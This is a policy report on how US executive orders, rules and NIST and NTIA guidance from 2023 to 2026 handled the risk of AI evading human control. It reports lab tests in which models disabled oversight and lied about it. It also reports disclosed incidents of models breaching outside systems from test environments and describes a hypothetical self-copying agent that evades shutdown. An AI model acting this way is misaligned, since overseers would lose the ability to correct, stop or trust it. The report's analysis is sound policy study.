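# Loss of control as a risk in US federal AI guidance, 2023 to 2025

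## What loss of control means, and how federal AI guidance works

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which listed a model's potential to evade human control alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Technical guidance that federal agencies wrote the following year left this risk out. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order, and his administration shifted federal AI testing towards cyber, biological and chemical threats. Related concerns reappeared in September 2026 in a voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies. These changes raise the question of which extreme risks from AI the US government treats as its responsibility, and why.

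### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. A criminal who has a chatbot write malicious code is misusing it, and the model does what the criminal wants. In an ordinary malfunction, nobody intends the harm, and people can fix the mistake once somebody notices it. For example, a chatbot might invent a fact that a user relies on. In a loss of control, people can't fix the problem even after somebody notices it. Suppose an operator tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) to stop, but the agent has already copied itself to another server and keeps running there, so switching off the first machine won't stop it. This can happen without anyone intending it.

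*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, makes nearly the same distinctions. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, but in a separate section from what it calls reliability challenges, such as fabricated information and flawed code.

The line between misuse and loss of control is not always clear. Someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less of it, and that misuse would become a loss of control. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reads and obeys them. To the agent's owner, this looks like a loss of control, but it counts as misuse because an attacker directed the agent.

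Definitions differ on how much control must be lost. For Bengio and colleagues, the system must be outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces a looser definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which people lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not require the loss to be permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) broadens the term to include control that people passively cede as well as control that AI systems actively undermine. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries give enough support for a common, clear definition. The definition at the start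 of this section is closer to the European one than to that of Bengio and colleagues, so it includes small and local episodes as well as catastrophes.

It also takes in two rather different pictures. One is a model that deceives its overseers. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs"; models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. (Deception here means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. It implies nothing about consciousness.)

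In the other picture, an agent oversteps its instructions, which it can do without deceiving anyone. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays a case from that summer in which Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. An outside contractor had misconfigured the setup, which gave the model unintended internet access. The case shows an agent acting where nobody meant it to, but it would probably not count as loss of control under the strict definition, because an operator who can still switch a model off has not lost control for good.

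Bengio and colleagues think the severe scenarios require three conditions at once. A system needs sufficient capabilities, including deception, evasion of oversight, long-range planning and the ability to copy itself. It needs a propensity to use them against human wishes. And people have to deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to run code. Testers can measure a capability without learning whether a model would ever use it, which is one reason test results are limited evidence of risk.

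Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible, and others think the scenarios will never arise. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These are cases of overstepping, and the *Singapore Consensus*, from August 2026, still distinguishes evidence about component capabilities from evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

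Much of the US policy that bears on loss of control does not use the phrase. Biden's order refers to evasion of human control, and his 2024 national security memorandum refers to "system autonomy". A memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 requires AI systems in national security work to be "steerable, and controllable", and the September accord concerns models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A better test of whether a passage bears on loss of control is whether it would apply to a model that acts against its operators' wishes when no user intends harm.

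### The documents and their force

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction from Congress's research service, that an order has the force of law only if the president draws on a power that the Constitution grants or that Congress has delegated. Orders mostly affect private companies indirectly, through the actions agencies take in response. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave most of his instructions to agencies, but he also relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models report to the government. Developers were to report on their training runs, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts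 to find a model's flaws and dangerous capabilities.

A national security memorandum is a type of presidential directive. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its label, so a memorandum can bind agencies as firmly as an executive order can. Biden's October 2024 memorandum applies primarily to the government rather than the private sector, according to the entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

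A proposed rule is a draft regulation that an agency publishes for comment, and it binds no one until the agency issues a final version. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a proposed rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have turned the reporting duty in Biden's order into a standing regulation requiring quarterly reports, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, two months before Trump revoked the order behind it.

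Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the least formal force. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary, and so is the framework's companion for generative AI, known as the Generative AI Profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024).

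Yet other documents can give voluntary guidance more force, and Executive Order 14110 did so in two ways. Developers had to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". The Department of Homeland Security had to incorporate the Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, and officials then had to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. An omission from NIST's voluntary guidance therefore matters because the same risk could also be left out of binding requirements.

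The remaining kinds are simpler:

- An agency report contains findings or recommendations and leaves the decision to others. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, published one in July 2024 on models whose weights anyone can download.
- A strategy plan sets priorities, which agencies pursue with the powers they already have. Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in January 2025 and gave his advisers 180 days to write it.
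- A voluntary accord is a public promise. The one of September 2026 creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, as Mascellino reports.

The White House sets direction through orders, memoranda and plans. The Commerce Department turns some of that into rules through the Bureau of Industry and Security, and some into voluntary guidance through NIST. NIST's AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, tests models and writes guidelines. Other departments have been involved from the start. Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools to test for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the National Security Agency and the Treasury lead much of the work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), according to the task list in the Congressional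 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What survives when a president revokes an order

A president can normally undo an earlier executive order by signing a new one, without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written the old order into statute. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made most federal contractors post a notice about union membership. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009.

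When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, companies' duty to share safety test results ended immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The guidance that Biden had told NIST to write did not lapse in the same way, because NIST had already published it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that by July 2024 agencies had finished every task with a 270-day deadline.

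Trump instead ordered a review of everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, through Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that officials found to conflict with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, as appropriate and within the law. The order set a 60-day deadline for revising two memoranda from the White House budget office and did not mention any NIST publication.

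The Generative AI Profile was still on NIST's website in December 2025, and it still referred to Biden's order. NIST's page on the order consists of one sentence giving the dates it was issued and rescinded. The 2024 guidance therefore remained available after the order was revoked, and the revocation cannot explain why anything left out of the guidance under Biden stayed out.

### Five questions for every document

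Documents as unlike as a presidential order and a technical manual are hard to compare directly. Five questions make it easier:

1. Do the authors name the risk? A plain description counts, whatever term they choose.
2. Do they explain it, by showing how a model could escape control or what evidence there is?
3. Do they order anyone to test for it?
4. Do they advise developers or users on how to manage it?
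5. Does the document bind anyone, and if so, an agency or a company?

A yes to one question is weak evidence of a yes to the others. A president can include a risk in a definition without assigning anyone to measure it, and an agency can describe a danger at length in a manual that every company is free to ignore. The fifth question needs some care because a document may be binding on only some of the subjects it covers.

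### Timeline

| Date | Document | Kind | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | President Biden |
| 26 July 2024 | Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Voluntary guidance | NIST |
| July 2024 | *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), first draft | Draft voluntary guidance | AI Safety Institute, NIST |
| July 2024 | Report on models with widely available weights | Agency report | National Telecommunications and Information Administration |
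| 11 September 2024 | Reporting requirements for advanced AI models | Proposed rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum on AI | National security memorandum | President Biden |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148, revoking 14110 | Executive order | President Trump |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Executive order | President Trump |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Strategy plan | White House |
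| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | President Trump |
| 5 June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | National security memorandum | President Trump |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary accord | President Trump and six companies |

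## Executive Order 14110 names evasion of human control

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), refers to evading human control only once, in Section 3(k)'s definition of a "dual-use foundation model". (In export law, dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses.) The order used "dual-use foundation model" wherever an instruction was meant to cover the most capable general-purpose models, so the wording of the definition affects much of what the order did about extreme risks.

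### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

A model has to meet every part of the definition. Four parts concern how its developer built it and how general it is:

- The developer trained it on broad data, and not only on, say, chest X-rays.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learned by predicting missing pieces of its training data, such as the next word of a sentence, without people labelling the examples.
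- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.

These tests are loose, since "tens of billions" has no exact lower limit and "generally" leaves room for models that learned partly in other ways. The definition also excludes small or single-purpose models, however much harm they could do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) deliberately left narrow models out of a similar definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July of that year. They reasoned that the harm from a model built to find toxic compounds, for example, is intended or at least foreseeable, so more targeted rules suit such models better. They worried about general-purpose models because these can develop dangerous abilities that nobody planned.

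The fifth part of the definition requires that the model show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or that someone could easily modify it to do so. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the point about modification in CNAS's annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2 November 2023). Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying a finished one may cost only a few hundred. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can easily remove the refusals. A model that declines to help with a weapon therefore still counts if cheap retraining would make it help. Under the last sentence of section 3(k), a model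 also still counts if it has safeguards that try to stop users from exploiting a dangerous capability.

The drafters then gave three examples of how a model could pose a serious risk:

1. It could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
2. It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets.
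3. It could pose a risk by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as by" introduce the list, so a model could also qualify through some other serious risk.

Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative", and added that early abilities in the best models of the day suggested future systems could have these capabilities. The footnotes in Anderljung and colleagues' paper show that in 2023 the third risk, evasion of human control, rested more on theory than the other two. For weapons, the paper cites experiments. One group of researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Another group had connected a language model to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and reported that it would sometimes outline and carry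 out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues had only arguments to cite for evasion of control. They wrote that it was unclear whether models would develop in that direction, but that "it seems rash to dismiss the possibility".

### Who does the evading

In its third example, Executive Order 14110 describes a model that permits evasion of human control, but does not specify who evades whose control. In the first example, non-experts get the weapons, and in the second, attackers presumably run the cyber operations.

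Either a model or a person using one could evade human control. A model might hide what it is doing from the people supervising it, for instance by behaving well whenever it detects a test, which would be a case of loss of control. A person might instead use a model to evade oversight, such as a trader who uses one to disguise illegal trades from a bank's compliance staff. That would be misuse, because the model is doing exactly as it is told.

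Several features of the text favour the misuse reading. "Permitting" is an odd verb for something a model does itself, and it fits better if the model gives somebody else the means. The other two examples are about people using models to do harm. The sentence on safeguards, which covers all three examples, mentions only safeguards against users "taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". It doesn't mention safeguards that restrain the model itself, such as monitoring its actions, which are the ones that matter if the model is evading control.

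The word "human," however, makes more sense if the thing under control is a machine. A trader who fools a compliance department is evading oversight, but hardly anyone would call that evading *human* control.

The history of the phrase also supports reading it as about the model. Anderljung and colleagues had listed "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among the dangerous capabilities that a future model might have. There the model is plainly what evades control, and their footnote explains that AI systems could be extremely hard to control if they develop the ability and the propensity to deceive their users. The order uses almost the same words, but adds "or oversight" and changes "evading" to "permitting the evasion of". The second change, which removed the model as the evader, may have been made only to match "lowering" and "enabling" in the other two examples.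 The US government was thinking about the control of AI systems that week, since two days after Biden signed the order it joined the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to unintended issues of control.

The drafters therefore probably meant evasion by the model itself. But the wording also allowed officials to read the third criterion as being about misuse, and their reading would affect what testers did. Testers can check for misuse by asking a model to help deceive someone and seeing how well it does. To check for loss of control, they have to find out whether the model is deceiving them, and a good result is less reassuring because a model skilled at deception might produce one too.

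On either reading, the definition in section 3(k) covers only how well a model performs at risky tasks, whereas Anderljung and colleagues' footnote mentions both ability and propensity. Leaving out propensity matters less for weapons, because the person who wants the weapon supplies the intent. It matters more for deception, because the definition includes a model that could deceive its overseers but never would.

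### Two sources from July 2023

The order and Anderljung and colleagues' paper have more in common than one phrase. The paper gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert to design and make biological or chemical weapons, spreading highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. The order gives three of these in the same sequence, leaving out disinformation. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, though not all of them necessarily agreed with all of it. The resemblance suggests that the order's drafters borrowed from the paper, but doesn't prove it. The phrase may have been in common use among people discussing AI regulation that summer.

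The other source is a set of voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House on 21 July 2023. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company red-team new models more powerful than any then on the market. They said the testing would give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of models using tools and interacting with other systems; the capacity of models to copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias.

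The commitments do not contain the phrase about evading control through deception, but they seem to be the source of another passage of the order, on reporting. Until NIST had written its guidance on red-team tests, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect real or virtual events, and "self-replication or propagation". These closely match the first four subjects in the companies' commitments, in the same sequence.

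The order addresses loss of control in two passages. The definition mentions deception, while the interim reporting list includes self-replication but not deception. These are different abilities, since a model could deceive its overseers without being able to copy itself, and a computer worm copies itself without deceiving anyone about its aims. The order does not explain how the two passages relate.

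### The tasks that followed from each risk

The order's instructions on safety and security come in section 4, and there the three risks received very different treatment.

Biological and other CBRN threats received the most attention, including all of section 4.4. Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate within 180 days how people could misuse AI to develop or produce such threats, and to send him recommendations for regulating or overseeing the models concerned. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Other officials were to create a screening system for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, to stop customers from simply ordering the genetic sequence of a dangerous pathogen. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy from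 suppliers who follow the system. Agencies also had to check federal data for material that could help someone make CBRN weapons, and the Department of Energy's work on testing tools came under a section other than 4.4.

Section 4.3 deals mostly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Regulators had 90 days to assess how AI could make infrastructure such as power grids more vulnerable to failures and attacks, and had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. The Treasury was to publish advice for banks within 150 days. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were each to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems. In section 4.2(c), Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Most of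 this work concerned defending computer systems, and relatively little concerned measuring a model's ability to attack them, but the order assigned the work to named officials and set deadlines.

Loss of control received no section and no task of its own. Beyond the interim reporting list, the order contains only passages that come near the subject:

- Agencies reviewing federal data were to look out for data that could aid the development of "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". The concern there is what people might build with the data.
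- The White House budget office was to give agencies recommendations on testing generative AI for "deceptive" outputs. The word stands in a list with discriminatory, misleading and inflammatory outputs, so it concerns bad content and not a model that hides its behaviour from its operators.
- The definition of red-teaming includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as for misuse. That is broad enough to include a model resisting control, but it is a definition and instructs nobody.

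The third criterion could also have influenced agencies' work indirectly, because it helps define "dual-use foundation model." Biden told NIST to write guidelines for assessing and managing the safety of these models, and told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of those whose weights anyone can download. Either agency could have used the definition's three examples to decide which risks to study, but no instruction required it to. By contrast, when Biden told NIST to start creating benchmarks for harmful capabilities, he gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of where to focus.

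The interim reporting list required companies to hand over only the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four subjects, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. The list applied only until NIST issued its guidance, which would then determine whether companies still had to report on self-replication.

The order also set out no response to alarming results. Scharre pointed out that it did not address what the government would do if it judged a company's safety measures inadequate, or require companies to seek approval before releasing a model. Anderljung and colleagues had called for standards, reporting to regulators, and ways to make companies comply with the standards. The order began work on the first two for private developers.

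### Why computing power decided who had to report

The duty to report a model depended on how much computation went into training it, whether or not the company had found a dangerous ability in it. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, and the order set interim conditions until then. A general model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth as much. Companies also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast enough internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

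Clusters never run at full capacity, and Tim Fist, another of the think tank's researchers, took 30% as typical for training. At that rate, a cluster at the 10^20 threshold performs 3 × 10^19 useful operations per second and would take about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Fist rounded this to 40 days and estimated that such a cluster would need around 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023. The same calculation gives the other times below.

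| Training run | Operations | Share of the general threshold | Time on a 10^20 cluster at 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological models | 10^23 | One thousandth | 56 minutes |
| GPT-4, as estimated in 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | One fifth | 7.7 days |
| Threshold for general models | 10^26 | All of it | 39 days |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Scharre, who drew on leaked information because OpenAI had not published one. Officials had said they wanted the threshold to capture future systems, not existing ones. Scharre reported that the computing power used to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about 23 months, so developers could expect to cross the threshold around two years after GPT-4.

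The case for using computing power is mostly practical, because a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will take before it begins but can't know what the finished model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues wanted some safeguards to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, so they suggested first picking out the models to watch by whether their training used a very large amount of computing. They warned that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computing, and that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use as it stood.

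This choice was awkward for the third criterion because a company whose model had tricked its testers would have had nothing to report if training had taken 5 × 10^25 operations, while a company whose model had never deceived anybody would have had to report it if training had taken twice the threshold. The same was true of cyber capabilities, but the drafters set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. It applied even though many of these models were too narrow to meet the definition's requirement of broad data and wide application. Fist thought this made sense because such models offered "a pretty clear way for someone to cause a lot of harm". Deception would have been harder to single out in this way, since no particular kind of training data marks a model as likely to deceive.

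The duty to report test results seems to have covered very few finished models. In September 2024, almost a year after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The rest of the reporting duty applied more widely because it also covered plans to develop models. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

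### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

BIS wanted to replace the one-off survey with a standing obligation, and its proposed rule repeated the third criterion. The regulatory text in the Federal Register (2024) defines a dual-use foundation model almost exactly as section 3(k) does, with all three examples. In the preamble, where BIS explained the rule to the public, it quoted the definition but stopped just before the examples.

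Reporting again depended on computing power. Anyone in the United States, and any American company or citizen, would have had to email BIS each quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS left biological models to a separate survey. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters.

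The questions had to cover training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of relevant red-team tests. BIS added a fourth subject that was not in Biden's list, which was other information about safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". This would have let BIS ask companies whether their models could evade control, but did not require it to. The interim list's four subjects, including self-replication, appear in the preamble but not in the regulatory text.

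The preamble also gives BIS's reasons for wanting the information. BIS needed to know whether American companies were producing enough of these models for the defence industry, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether they could withstand cyberattacks. It also had to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors using them. BIS mentioned tests for self-replication under this last reason, so it treated an ability that matters most when a model acts on its own as something hostile people might exploit. Its press release similarly refers to models that can withstand cyberattacks and have a limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

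The rule's legal basis probably explains part of this. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Concerns about unreliable equipment or hostile states fit that purpose easily. BIS did write that products built on these models might behave unpredictably and cause dangerous accidents, possibly with loss of life. This concern about malfunction comes closer to loss of control than anything else in the preamble, but BIS did not discuss a model that resists correction.

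BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The proposed rule had cited the order as a legal authority, along with the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegated powers under that act. The revocation removed the instruction to survey AI developers and the definition that BIS had copied, but BIS still had the power to survey companies.

### The export rule of January 2025

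A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much larger regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It tightened export controls on advanced chips and added a control on model weights. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the control on weights applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private.

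The third criterion had no part in how this control worked, so an official applying the rule would never have needed to ask whether a model could deceive its operators. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) summarises the test for controlled models as an adjustable threshold of computing power, which BIS set at 10^26 operations, as in Biden's order. Above that level, the need for a licence depended on who would receive the weights and where. A company headquartered in a listed country could receive them without a licence under certain conditions, including some on the security of the building where it stored them. The rule also covered weights produced abroad in facilities that used controlled American chips, including versions trained further. In the rule, BIS also warned cloud companies that if they helped a customer from outside the listed countries to train such a model, the weights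 were likely to leave the United States.

Export controls are meant to restrict who can obtain something, so the omission is not surprising. Strict storage rules might also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights to an outside server, but only as a side effect of protecting the weights from thieves and foreign governments.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month, under the new administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime and indicated that a replacement would follow.

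## July 2024: two Commerce Department documents set the risk aside as speculative

Two Commerce Department agencies encountered the third criterion in 2024 in work assigned by Executive Order 14110. NIST released the Generative AI Profile on 26 July, 270 days after Biden signed the order. Four days later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, released its report on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA explained in a footnote why it would not discuss loss of control in any depth, while NIST left the risk out of the Profile without naming it. Both agencies reasoned that some risks were still too speculative to address.

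### NTIA's footnote on the third criterion

Biden had asked for advice on the risks and benefits of publishing a model's weights, and on what the government should do about it. NTIA gathered 332 public comments for *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Once a developer has released weights, it can't withdraw them, see what people do with them, or stop anyone from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. But publication also lets smaller companies and academic researchers build on the model, and lets a hospital run it on its own machines without sending patient data to the developer. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions were needed or that they would never be appropriate. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described its position as a call to monitor open models without mandating restrictions on them.

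NTIA copied the order's definition of the models it was writing about, including all three examples of serious risk. In a footnote to the third example in its *Glossary*, NTIA wrote that the provision "refers to the as-yet speculative risk that AI systems will evade human control", and listed deception, obfuscation and self-replication as ways this might happen. The order had left it unclear whether the model or its user does the evading, and NTIA took it to be the model. NTIA also added self-replication, which the order had mentioned in a separate passage. So at least one agency using the definition read the third example as being about loss of control.

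NTIA gave two reasons for going no further. For a loss of control to do harm, a system would probably need capabilities beyond any known at the time, and people would have to give it wider permissions and more resources than AI systems then had. These conditions match two of the three that Bengio and colleagues later set out, capabilities and opportunity. NTIA did not mention the third, a propensity to act against human wishes.

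According to NTIA, the agents of 2024 were not capable of carrying out complex or open-ended tasks independently. It quoted an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the explainer, agents had done well at Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real-life use, and researchers were often working on narrow jobs such as booking flights. NTIA wrote that because the work was at such an early stage, its report could not "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

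The footnote also includes a caveat that people can strip superficial safeguards from open models, customise them, and run them with more permissions and in other settings than the developer intended. This weakens the argument from permissions. A company that keeps its weights private can decide that its model will never run code unsupervised, but once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can decide otherwise, including the least careful users. The developer can also no longer switch the model off everywhere. Open weights are therefore one of the more natural contexts for discussing loss of control, but NTIA raised the point without pursuing it.

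NTIA's premise about agents no longer holds. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies routinely let them run code and use the internet. This has sometimes had unauthorised results, as several developers disclosed that year. NTIA's broader judgement about capabilities held up somewhat longer, and Bengio and colleagues still held much the same view in February 2026.

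### Monitoring risks before they arrive

NTIA thought the government should pay attention to risks before the evidence had been gathered. Its *Recommendations* advised the government to keep a portfolio of risks that future open models might pose, "including unlikely risks". Each risk would have one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible policy responses. Officials would consider acting when an indicator reached its threshold.

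A leading indicator is a sign of what open models will later be able to do. The best closed models are one such sign, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities after a delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Officials have to act during that time, since it may be impossible to remove a capability from open models once one of them has it. NTIA also suggested watching the ability of AI agents to manipulate the external environment, and recommended research on "risks of human deception" as well as on weapons and cybersecurity.

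Loss of control would fit this scheme well. The indicator could be the length of the tasks that agents complete without help, the threshold could be a working day, and the response could be a review before any developer publishes the weights of such a model. NTIA included no such entry, and it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from foundation models. It also conceded that evidence in favour of restrictions "might arise only after AI models with those capabilities" already existed or were public. That concession applies to the footnote too, because an agency that waits for capable agents before it discusses how they might escape control will start the discussion when the agents are already in use.

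### The Generative AI Profile's twelve risks

NIST wrote the Profile for any organisation that designs, develops or uses generative AI, from the largest developers to a bank with a chatbot. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, followed by more than 200 suggested actions, each labelled with the risks it addresses. The right-hand column below shows how NIST suggested grouping the risks.

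| Risk | What it covers | Suggested group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons and other dangerous materials | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model makes confidently | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | All three groups |
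| Environmental impacts | Effects of the computing that models need | Systemic |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance and overly uniform output | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, needless distrust and emotional attachment | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
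| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | Systemic |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults without their consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data and software that nobody has vetted properly | Malfunction |

In one sentence, Autio and colleagues said they had focused on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and had not considered "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI means generative AI). They said future updates might add risks. They gave no example of a risk they had excluded, so a reader new to the field would not learn from the Profile that loss of control was a candidate for inclusion.

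*Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, suggested adding six risks to NIST's list. One of the researchers was Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper contains the phrase about evading human control that the order nearly repeats. Two of the suggested risks, "loss of control" and "persuasion and deception", do not appear on the final list. The other four (labour automation, accidents, collective failure and election interference) do not have their own headings. Some of those four were hardly speculative, so NIST may also have been reluctant to make the list any longer.

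The filter doesn't quite match the Profile's own definition of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The Profile distinguishes unlikely risks from those that are "more speculative and therefore uncertain". Excluding a risk as speculative therefore means that nobody had enough evidence to say how likely or serious it was, not that NIST thought it improbable or minor.

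### Where the third criterion drops out

The Profile's first footnote quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but stops after the words "applicable across a wide range of contexts". The quoted part describes how large and general a model is. NIST left out the rest of the sentence, which describes what makes a model dangerous. It requires that the model perform well at seriously risky tasks, and then gives the three examples.

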